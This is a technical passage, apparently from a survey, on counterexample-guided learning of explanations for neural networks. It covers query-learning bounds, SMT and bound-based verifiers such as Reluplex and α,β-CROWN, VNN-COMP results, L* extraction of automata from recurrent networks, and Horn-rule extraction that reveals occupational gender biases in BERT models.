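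For a finite language, some learner needs an expected number of queries at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension, provided the checker would choose counterexamples the same way if the candidate and the network were swapped. This condition holds for random counterexamples and for a checker that always returns the simplest one. An ordinary solver may not satisfy it, because the counterexample it returns depends on its internal search. For an infinite language, no single limit on the number of queries covers every target, even with random counterexamples. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) proves a limit on the average number of queries when the target is also random.

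Changing the learner's language can help more than changing the checker. Chase and Freitag note that if the learner may also propose "the output is always 0", the only possible counterexample is the answer itself. Adding this formula cuts the worst case from 999 counterexamples to one.

A learner can go further and propose a majority vote, which outputs whatever most of the remaining candidates output on each input. Every counterexample then removes at least half of them. But the vote may not belong to the language. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the candidates are rankings, and the vote can place a above b, b above c and c above a, which is not a ranking. A vote among hundreds of formulas would also be no easier to read than the network.

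### Does the type of counterexample matter?

Jha and Seshia (2015) asked in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* whether better counterexamples would let the loop learn things it otherwise couldn't. In their model, the target and the candidates are sets of natural numbers. The learner receives a stream of positive examples that eventually lists every member of the target, and the checker returns numbers that a candidate wrongly includes. The learner succeeds if it proposes the target from some point on, even if it cannot detect that it has finished. A learner's power is the range of families of sets on which it can succeed.

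| Counterexamples the checker returns | Power with unlimited memory | Power with bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| The smallest one | equal | equal |
| Only those below a fixed size | less | less |
| Only those smaller than some earlier positive example | less | incomparable |

Returning the smallest counterexample adds no power because the learner can find it from any other counterexample. If the checker returns 50, the learner can test the smaller numbers one at a time. Limiting counterexamples to a fixed size reduces power because the checker gives the same replies for two sets that differ only above the limit. For a network that reads strings, a checker that tries only strings of up to 20 symbols likewise can't distinguish two automata that first differ on strings of 21 symbols.

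The last row is less obvious. If the target is "0 to k", every number that a candidate wrongly includes is larger than every positive example, so the restricted checker never returns a counterexample to a set that is too large. But the restriction can also help a learner with bounded memory, which can't store most of its examples. The learner can deliberately include a wrong number in its candidate. If the checker returns that number, some earlier positive example was larger, and the learner can use such replies to recover information it no longer stores. Jha and Seshia give one family that is learnable only with the restricted checker and another that is learnable only with the unrestricted one. The trick has little value for explaining networks, since a learner that no longer has an output can run the network again.

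Counterexample types with equal power can still differ in how fast they make the loop, a question Jha and Seshia left for later work. According to *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025), the running time of Angluin's L* no longer depends on the length of the counterexamples if the teacher always returns a shortest one.

A checker that only answers "no" slows the learner down far more. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no learner can then identify every automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its size. The hard cases are automata that accept a single string. With two letters, there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20. An automaton that accepts only one of them has 22 states, but each "no" may rule out only one of the possible automata.

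### How few examples could be enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied a teacher who knows the answer and wants to convey it with as few labelled examples as possible. The examples must leave only one candidate standing, so that any learner that respects them ends up with the right one. The teaching dimension of a language is the number of examples that its hardest candidate needs:

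TD(L) = max over E in L of (the size of the smallest example set that only E fits)

The teacher needs two examples to convey a threshold. For t = 500, these are the output 0 at 499 and the output 1 at 500.

The number of examples needed can vary greatly within one language. In the "and"/"or" language of the ten-input run, four examples single out "x1 and (x2 or x3)". The network outputs 1 on 1100000000 and 1010000000, and 0 on 0111111111 and 1001111111. These four are enough because the language has no negation, so switching an input from 0 to 1 can never switch a formula's output from 1 to 0. The rule "at least five of the ten inputs are 1" needs 462 examples, namely all 252 inputs with exactly five 1s and all 210 with exactly four. If any one of them is left out, some other formula in the language fits the rest.

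Jha and Seshia prove that, for the hardest target in a finite language, the loop needs at least TD(L) examples. The theorem assumes that every query that doesn't end the loop yields one example, and that exactly one function is correct, which is always true when the target is a network. The proof also assumes that the examples alone identify the target.

An ordinary run need not meet that last condition. The learner that tries the lowest threshold first needs at most one counterexample for any threshold t if the checker always returns the most helpful one, t − 1, even though the teaching dimension is 2. That counterexample leaves many higher thresholds possible, but the learner tries t next because it is the lowest one left, and the checker confirms it.

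Kumar, Chen and Singla show in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* that, with the most helpful counterexamples, the number needed equals the teaching dimension if the learner has no preference among the candidates that fit and may pick the worst of them. If the learner ranks the candidates in a fixed order, the number can be lower. In their generalisation of thresholds to several dimensions, it falls from two to one.

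The gap can be much larger if "always 0" is added to the thousand candidates "x = 1" to "x = 1000". To convey "always 0" by examples alone, a teacher has to show all 1,000 inputs, because each rules out only one rival. Goldman and Kearns show that no language of this size can have a higher teaching dimension. A loop that starts with "always 0" needs no counterexamples if that is the right answer, because the solver returns *unsat* on its first call.

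Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite problem with the fewest queries is NP-hard for every method of this family in which the learner can ask whether a candidate is correct. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems. Each example eliminates some of the wrong candidates, and choosing the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A loop that takes whatever counterexample comes back still stops, and it doesn't need to find the fewest queries.

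### When the network has no short description

The smallest-first guarantee assumes that the language contains a correct explanation, but for a trained network the language often doesn't. For example, a network with a single unit can take two whole numbers, x and y, and output 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. If the candidate explanations are decision trees that compare one input at a time with a constant, each leaf covers a rectangle of inputs. The network outputs 1 at (3, 3) and (8, 8), but any rectangle that contains both points also contains (3, 8), where the output is 0. The same problem arises for any two points with x = y, so each of these points needs its own leaf.

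If the inputs have no upper limit, no finite tree is correct. But any finite list of examples has a tree that fits it, so the learner can always propose another candidate, and the checker always refutes it. The trees grow and the loop never ends, even if the learner always proposes the smallest tree that fits.

If both inputs run from 0 to 99, the loop will find a correct tree, but it will have at least 100 leaves with output 1, too many for most readers to accept as an explanation. If the user caps the trees at 20 leaves, the loop must stop and report that no candidate fits, which proves that no tree within the cap matches the network on this domain. A better remedy is to let the trees compare the inputs with each other, because "x ≥ y" is then among the shortest candidates.

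With an infinite language, a user can't tell whether a loop that has run for 500 rounds will end in the next round or never. Limiting the size of candidates makes the language finite, which guarantees that the loop ends. pacX, a later tool that checks explanations with random tests, builds on these termination results. Limiting time or rounds is simpler, but the last candidate may not be the best one so far. Each new candidate fits more examples than the one before it, but it can be wrong on more inputs, as the sixth candidate in the ten-input run was.

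## Asking a solver about a neural network, from 2017

The limits in the previous section are on the number of calls to a checker, and they assume that the checker always returns an answer. Before 2017, solvers could do so only for very small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the dedicated tools of the time could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

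### Writing the network as constraints

Solvers are good at linear constraints, meaning equations and inequalities that add up variables and multiply them only by constants. Most of a network already has this form, and the exception is the activation function. For a unit with input a and output h, the condition h = ReLU(a) means

(a ≥ 0 and h = a)  or  (a ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. Each case is linear by itself, so the difficulty comes from the "or" that joins them.

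The first section mentioned a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1), that outputs 1 when either is above 0. Suppose its inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1. A learner might propose the old formula with rounded inputs, "x1 > 0.5 and (x2 > 0.5 or x3 > 0.5)". To refute it, the solver looks for values that satisfy all of these lines together:

```
domain       0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1
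network      a1 = x1 + x2 − 1,  h1 = ReLU(a1)
             a2 = x1 + x3 − 1,  h2 = ReLU(a2)
             y = h1 + h2
candidate    E is true exactly when x1 > 0.5 and (x2 > 0.5 or x3 > 0.5)
difference   (E and y ≤ 0)  or  (not E and y > 0)
```

The network outputs 1 exactly when y is above 0, so the last line requires the two labels to differ.

Suppose first that the candidate outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The two units have four on/off combinations, and the candidate can output 0 in two ways (x1 is at most 0.5, or x2 and x3 are both at most 0.5), which makes eight linear problems. With x1 ≤ 0.5 and both units off, y is 0, so there is no solution. With x1 ≤ 0.5 and only the first unit on, x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 is a solution. The network computes 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and outputs 1, while the candidate outputs 0. The solver returns this input as a counterexample and can skip the other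 problems.

Now suppose the candidate gives 1 and the network gives 0. There are eight problems again, but bounds on the units' inputs are enough to show that none has a solution. If x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, then a1 is above 0, so the first unit must be on, which rules out half of the combinations. Since h1 is then above 0 and h2 is never negative, y cannot be 0. The same argument works for x1 and x3. The candidate is therefore always right when it gives 1 but sometimes wrong when it gives 0. If the candidate language allows sums of inputs, a later round can find "x1 + x2 > 1 or x1 + x3 > 1", which matches the network exactly.

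Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90, so a solver has to avoid checking most of them.

Many candidates need no formula of their own in the query. In a decision tree that compares single inputs with constants, each leaf assigns one label to a box of inputs. The solver can check each leaf as in the first section, with one query for each of the other labels, so a tree with 20 leaves and five possible labels needs 80 queries. Each query is a standard network verification problem, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines by a condition on the input and an "unsafe" condition on the output. Most researchers in the field use verification to test robustness, where the box contains all small changes to one image. Their tools can also check boxes used to explain a network, without modification.

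### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers handle the "or" by trying both cases, which soon becomes too slow. Katz and colleagues instead extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Their solver, Reluplex, fixes violated ReLUs in the same way and tries separate cases only as a last resort.

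The example in the Reluplex paper is a network with one input x and two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose output is the sum of the two. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. An output of 0 is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct. This violates the first unit's ReLU constraint, because the unit's input is still 0. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5. All constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex has found it without considering the on and off cases of either unit separately.

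In the paper's experiments, Reluplex split a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also kept updating the bounds. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

The main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues first gave several solvers eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Z3 and CVC4, two widely used SMT solvers, solved none. Two other SMT solvers solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

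Harder queries took much longer. Reluplex took 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. Another query ran for 11 hours before it returned a counterexample, an input on which the network gave a different output from the lookup table it was meant to replace. A loop that needed 50 counterexamples at 11 hours each would run for more than three weeks.

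The Marabou tool began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, written from scratch with its own engine for linear constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the second version and lists a wide range of research that has used the tool.

### No method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network. To show that finding one is hard, they turn any SAT problem of a standard form into a network. The clause "p or q or r" becomes

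1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

which is 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − p. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n exactly when every clause is true. (A few extra units force each input to be close to 0 or 1.) A method that answered every network query quickly would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, and few computer scientists think that possible.

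The result concerns the worst case, and it still holds. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as NP-hard in general, while noting rapid progress in practice.

### Bounds instead of cases

Most of that progress came from tools that compute bounds on the network's units, layer by layer. The earlier network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), outputs the absolute value of x, so its output cannot exceed 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. But if we bound each unit separately, each lies between 0 and 1, so we learn only that the sum is at most 2, which does not rule out an output above 1.5.

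We can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of x at 0. In each half, one of the units is off, so the sum is at most 1. We can also avoid the split by writing each unit's bound in terms of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels, and the sum is again at most 1.

CROWN and its successors use bounds of this second kind. The best known of them, α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines. If the bounds still don't settle the query, it splits units into cases and computes new bounds for each case, a strategy called branch and bound. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many cases at once, which accounts for much of the method's speed.

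A verifier that only computes bounds is incomplete, meaning that it may return "unknown" however long it runs. A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases, so with enough time it will either prove the claim or refute it. Either kind can be sound, meaning that any claim it proves is true. A loop with an incomplete verifier is more likely to end with a candidate marked "unproved".

Many complete verifiers use an incomplete check inside their search. PEREGRiNN, for example, relaxes each ReLU to the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the tool picks a unit for which h came out too large, fixes it as on or off, and tries again. In *PEREGRINN*, Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) tested the tool on networks of 512 to 1,536 units.

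### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the queries, or 94%. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 with no wrong answers. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, largely built Vibecheck over two months.

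| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each query | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | part of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | fully connected | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| TinyImageNet | convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to one image | 177 of 200 |
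| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to one or more pixels of an image | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformer | attention, 2–3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |

Each ACAS Xu query had a limit of about two minutes, and three tools solved all 186.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the region matters at least as much, because in a tiny region the bounds fix most units as on or off. This is a problem for global explanations of image classifiers, which have to hold for every possible image. None of the image benchmarks covers a region remotely that large. But for networks with only a few inputs, a query about the whole domain is realistic, as the safety-certificate benchmark shows.

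The results also show that counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, follows the network's gradient to look for a counterexample, then attempts a proof using bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. This suits CEGIS, since every round except the last needs only a counterexample. A loop can use a quick search until it no longer finds counterexamples, then call the complete verifier.

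Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94. A false counterexample does little harm, since running the network exposes it. A false proof is worse, because the loop stops and returns a wrong explanation as proven.

The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so it can miss false proofs. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool claimed more than 123. ACT had 10 wrong answers elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so the score doesn't show whether ACT has a better method or a bug. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each tool to output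 a proof that a separate program can check.

### Exact proofs about rounded arithmetic

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step.

For the two-unit network above, the explanation "x1 + x2 > 1 or x1 + x3 > 1" is exact over the real numbers but can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits. If x1 = 1, x2 = 0.00000001 and x3 = 0, the explanation gives 1 because x1 + x2 is slightly above 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 rounds to 1, so the first unit computes 0 and the network outputs 0. If the program subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2, it avoids this rounding and the network outputs 1. The label therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines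 running the same network.

The solver's own rounding is a separate problem. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10^−6. Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. For later work, they suggest replaying the solution in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that another program can check. Some later tools include rounding error in their bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not on a graphics processor.

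The competition's organisers had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions let an input violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software version. If the output meets its condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs this close to the boundary always depends on the software.

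The same policy works for explanations, where the user runs each counterexample on the deployed network to check that it is real. For the final proof, the user can limit the claim to inputs where the winning label leads by more than rounding could change, which leaves a thin strip along the decision boundary without a guarantee. The ten-input network in the first section needs no such precaution because it uses only small whole numbers, which floating-point arithmetic represents exactly.

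### Rules about which neurons are on

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) used Reluplex to check explanations that a learner had produced. These explanations were rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network outputs this label".

They ran the network on a large set of inputs and recorded which neurons in a chosen layer were on, along with the label the network gave. They then trained an ordinary decision tree on this data, splitting on one neuron at a time. Each path from the root to a leaf is a possible rule. They dropped rules with exceptions in the data and ranked the rest by the number of inputs they cover. To check each remaining rule, they used a solver to look for an input that fits the on/off pattern but gets a different label.

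In their small example, the first layer has two neurons with inputs x1 − x2 and x1 + x2. From five inputs, the tree learns that the label is 1 when the first neuron is on and the second is off. A first-layer pattern like this translates directly into a condition on the inputs, here "x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0". A pattern in a deeper layer usually corresponds to many separate regions of the input space, so it covers more inputs but is harder to read.

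When the solver finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues narrow the rule. They add a condition for each other neuron in the layer that is always on or always off for the known inputs that fit the rule. If the check fails again, they pick one of these inputs and require every neuron in the layer to be on or off as it is for that input. If that fails too, they discard the rule.

This is only part of a counterexample loop. The counterexample shows that the rule is wrong, but it is never passed back to the learner, so the tree doesn't change. Each repair also shrinks the set of inputs that the rule covers, so the proven rules may leave much of the domain unexplained. Gopinath and colleagues mention the full loop, which would rebuild the tree after each counterexample, but they set it aside because it might need too many solver calls. Their procedure needs at most three calls per rule,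 a limit that made sense when a single call could run for hours.

They tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. Training the trees for all layers took under five minutes. The best rule for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, covered about 109,000 inputs. It failed its first check, but Reluplex proved a repaired version within five minutes. The repaired rule constrains 48 of the 50 neurons in its layer, so 109,000 is at best an upper limit on the number of inputs it covers.

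Gopinath and colleagues then broke this pattern into regions of the input space and proved about 3,600 of them, at roughly a minute each. To make a region readable, they fitted a box inside it. One box covers other aircraft at a distance of 37,087 to 60,760 and an angle of 1.28 to 1.57 radians, with a range for each of the two speeds, but only if the other aircraft's heading is exactly −3.14. The network provably advises "clear of conflict" throughout this box. All 20 boxes that the paper lists for proven regions fix the heading at a single value or within 0.01 radians, so each is a very thin slice of the domain.

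Coverage was also uneven on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They started from a single image, recorded the state of every neuron as a condition, and dropped conditions as long as the solver could still prove the label. The 22 rules they list cover between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, and nine of them cover ten images or fewer. For a larger digit network, they tested the rules on 5,000 images instead of using the solver.

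The rules also helped as intermediate steps in other proofs. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one ACAS Xu property directly. With the repaired rule as an intermediate step, it took two minutes to show that every input in question satisfies the rule and five to show that the rule implies the advice. An attempt to prove another property had timed out after 12 hours. When Gopinath and colleagues used the rule to divide the proof into parallel jobs, the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

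Prophecy, the tool from the first section, still uses this method. Its 2025 version can also build rules from the numerical values of neurons, an extension that the 2019 paper left to future work.

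## Automata and logical rules learned by querying a network, from 2017

The verifiers in the previous section work on networks with a fixed number of inputs, but recurrent networks read strings of any length, one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network computes a new state vector, often a few hundred numbers, from the old vector and the symbol. After the last symbol, a small classifier turns the vector into "accept" or "reject". A finite automaton works the same way, except that its state comes from a short list instead of a continuous space of vectors. In this section, the candidate explanations are automata, and the domain is the set of all strings over some alphabet.

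### How L* builds an automaton

Running the network answers the membership questions of Angluin's L*. L* relies on the fact that two strings can share a state if adding the same ending to both always gives the same answer for both. The smallest correct automaton has one state for each group of such strings.

L* records the answers in an observation table, described in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026). The rows are a set S of strings that stand for the states found so far, plus every extension of these strings by one symbol. The columns are a set E of endings. Each cell holds 1 if the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending, and 0 otherwise. L* treats strings with identical rows as the same state.

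The table has to pass two checks before L* can read an automaton off it:

- It is *closed* if the row of every extension also appears in S. Otherwise some arrow would lead to a state that isn't there, so L* moves the extension into S.
- It is *consistent* if strings in S with identical rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise one state would need two different arrows for one symbol, so L* adds an ending that separates the strings.

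The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct row in S. The extensions determine the arrows, and a state accepts if its cell for the empty ending is 1.

Suppose the network accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. L* starts with only the empty string, ε, in both S and E. The network outputs 1 for ε, 0 for a and 1 for b. No string in S has the same row as a, so L* moves a into S and runs the network on aa and ab, which outputs 1 and 0. The table is now closed and consistent. The resulting automaton has two states. Reading an a switches between them, and reading a b leaves the state unchanged. This automaton is correct, and L* found it with five runs of the network and no counterexamples.

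If the network instead accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, only one of these five answers changes: aa now gives 0. L* proposes an automaton whose rejecting state has no way out, so it accepts only strings without any a. The checker refutes it with aaa, and L* adds aaa and all its beginnings to S. The strings a and aa have the same row, but with another a they give 0 and 1. This makes the table inconsistent, so L* adds the ending "a" as a second column:

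| String | In S? | Ending ε | Ending a | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 | 0 | A |
| a | yes | 0 | 0 | B |
| aa | yes | 0 | 1 | C |
| aaa | yes | 1 | 0 | A |
| b | no | 1 | 0 | A |
| ab | no | 0 | 0 | B |
| aab | no | 0 | 1 | C |
| aaab | no | 1 | 0 | A |
| aaaa | no | 0 | 0 | B |

The automaton now has three states and is correct. L* needed the network's answers on 14 strings and asked two equivalence questions.

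Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. They proved that the running code stops and never returns an automaton larger than the smallest correct one, provided that some finite automaton matches all the answers and every counterexample is real. This holds even if the checker misses counterexamples. But the result is certain to be correct only if the checker never accepts an incorrect automaton, which is hard to ensure for a recurrent network.

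### No solver covers every length

A solver can treat a recurrent network that reads a fixed number of symbols, such as 20, as an ordinary network, but it has to start again for each new length. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with one hidden layer of ReLU units is equivalent to a given weighted automaton on strings of every length. A weighted automaton assigns each string a number instead of a yes or no.

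A network on a real computer has finitely many states because it rounds its numbers, but there can be too many states for this to help much. A state vector of 400 32-bit numbers can take up to 2^12,800 values.

### Comparing two guesses about the same network

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) answer the equivalence question approximately. They build a second automaton, the abstraction, by dividing the space of the network's state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. The first vector they reach in a region determines that state's label and arrows. The abstraction is crude, because other vectors in the region may behave differently. But if it and L*'s automaton classify a string differently, at least one of them must differ from the network on that string.

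The comparison follows both automata in parallel, starting from the empty string. If the network and L*'s automaton give different labels to a string along the way, that string is a counterexample and goes back to L*.

A less obvious conflict arises when two strings, w1 and w2, lead to the same region but to different states of L*'s automaton. L* always proposes a smallest automaton, so there must be an ending s such that the automaton accepts only one of w1s and w2s. The abstraction has to give w1s and w2s the same label. Weiss and colleagues therefore run the network on both. If L*'s automaton misclassifies either string, they return that string as a counterexample. If it classifies both correctly, the network distinguishes w1 from w2, so they split the region.

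For the multiple-of-three network, L* first proposes an automaton that accepts only strings without an a. The partition starts as a single region, so ε and a share a region but lead to different states of the automaton. The network accepts ε and rejects a, as the automaton predicts, so the region has to be split. If aa stays in the region of ε, then ε and aa conflict too. The automaton is right about both, so a second split follows. If aaa then falls into the region of ε, those two strings also conflict, but this time the automaton is wrong, because it rejects aaa and the network accepts it. L* receives aaa and adds its third state.

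If the first split had put aa in the same region as a, the comparison would have found no conflict, stopped before reaching aaa, and accepted the wrong automaton. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer than the later ones. They cut the space along about ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. Each later split adds only one region. It separates the new vector from the others in its region using a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

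Each conflict changes either the candidate, as in CEGIS, or the model of the system, as in CEGAR. Every counterexample is real, because the method checks each string against the network itself.

### Networks with perfect scores that were wrong

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of recurrent network. They trained every network until it made no errors on its training data. When an extraction ran out of time, they kept the last automaton L* had proposed.

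| Intended language | Network | Time | States | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark | GRU | under 2 s each | up to 5 | found the intended language each time |
| Three random 10-state languages over 3 letters | GRU | 11 s on average | 10 or 11 | at least 99.9% |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | LSTM | 400 s limit | 118 | at least 99.9% |
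| Simple lists in the JSON data format | GRU | 400 s limit | 441 | 100% on all samples |
| Simple e-mail addresses | LSTM | 400 s limit | 134 | close to chance on the training set |

They also trained 54 networks on random languages with 5 or 10 states, including the three in the table. For 36 of them, the extraction finished with exactly the intended automaton. For one, it stopped early, as described above, with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

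The digit network had scored 100% on 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the intended automaton, which anyone relying on the test score would have accepted. The comparison continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network also accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The e-mail network also had a perfect score on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepts "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @.

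Random testing was a much worse equivalence test than comparing automata. On the e-mail network, it found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from the string supplied at the start. Weiss and colleagues compared the two tests on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. L* proposed automata that were correct up to some nesting depth, and most counterexamples raised that depth by one. On the GRU, comparing automata reached depth 8 and 99.98% agreement on the training set, while random testing reached depth 2 and 87%. The shortest string that refutes a depth-2 automaton is "((()))", which a random six-symbol string from this 28-symbol alphabet matches about once in 480 million tries. A sampler designed to produce nested parentheses would have done better, but designing one requires knowing what the network was meant to learn.

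Late in the same run, the comparison also returned an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts. Random testing did not find one.

Some other methods don't search for counterexamples, so an exception like "25.net" shows up only if it is in the data. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata for all the Tomita languages by merging states. They also found that extraction works better if training continues after the network has learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compresses the network's state space. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from recorded runs of the network and merge states whose vectors point in similar directions. Their automata can read sequences of real numbers because each arrow carries an interval instead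 of a letter. They report 100% fidelity with at most four states on the original Tomita languages and on versions with real numbers.

### Horn rules from language models

L* has a counterpart for learning Horn rules, which either have the form "if a and b, then c" or state that a combination never occurs ("a and b is impossible"). For n features and m rules, the classic algorithm needs on the order of mn equivalence questions and m²n membership questions, according to *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018).

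Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, adapted the algorithm to neural networks and applied it to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in missing words. Each example lists a period of birth, a continent, an occupation and a gender. The program writes a sentence from the first three, such as "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and the model fills in the pronoun. The answer to a membership question is yes if the pronoun matches the gender in the example. Blum and colleagues answer equivalence questions by testing a batch of random examples.

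Suppose an example describes a male nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, and the model writes "She" for it. The example is rejected, and the learner needs to find out which features matter. If it already has another rejected example, say a male nurse born in Asia after 1970, it tests only the features they share, "nurse" and "male". If that is rejected too, the learner can propose the rule "nurse and male is impossible". It later removes any rule that an accepted example violates.

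A network rarely follows Horn rules exactly. Suppose it accepts an input only if feature b or feature c is present. A Horn rule that excludes an input with neither feature would have to require b or require c, but requiring b would wrongly reject c alone, and requiring c would wrongly reject b alone. The classic algorithm can alternate between such rules forever. Blum and colleagues detect the problem by checking whether a rejected example consists of exactly the features that some accepted examples share. If so, no set of Horn rules can reject it and accept the others, so they exclude that single input with a special rule and continue.

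The adapted algorithm always stops if it receives correct answers to its equivalence questions. It returns the *Horn envelope*, the strongest set of Horn rules that every input accepted by the network satisfies. The network may also reject inputs that satisfy every rule. The number of questions is manageable if there are few such inputs, but it can grow exponentially if there are many.

With a limit of 200 equivalence questions, five rules appeared in all ten runs on all four models. They state that priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are never female, and that nurses are never male. Blum and colleagues had already found the same biases by averaging the models' pronoun probabilities, so the rules are plausible but not surprising. A less predictable rule, that a male singer was born before 1875, appeared in seven of ten runs on RoBERTa-large with 100 questions. An average over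 all singers would hide this condition. The rules describe the models' behavior on only one sentence template, though, and the paper cites evidence that changing a template's tense can change the link between gender and occupation.

One run with 200 questions took about 12 to 16 hours. The attributes allow at most 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, counting "unknown" as a value of each attribute. Running the model on all of them in advance would have allowed an exact check instead of the random test. This would soon become impossible for richer sentences.

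### Transformers

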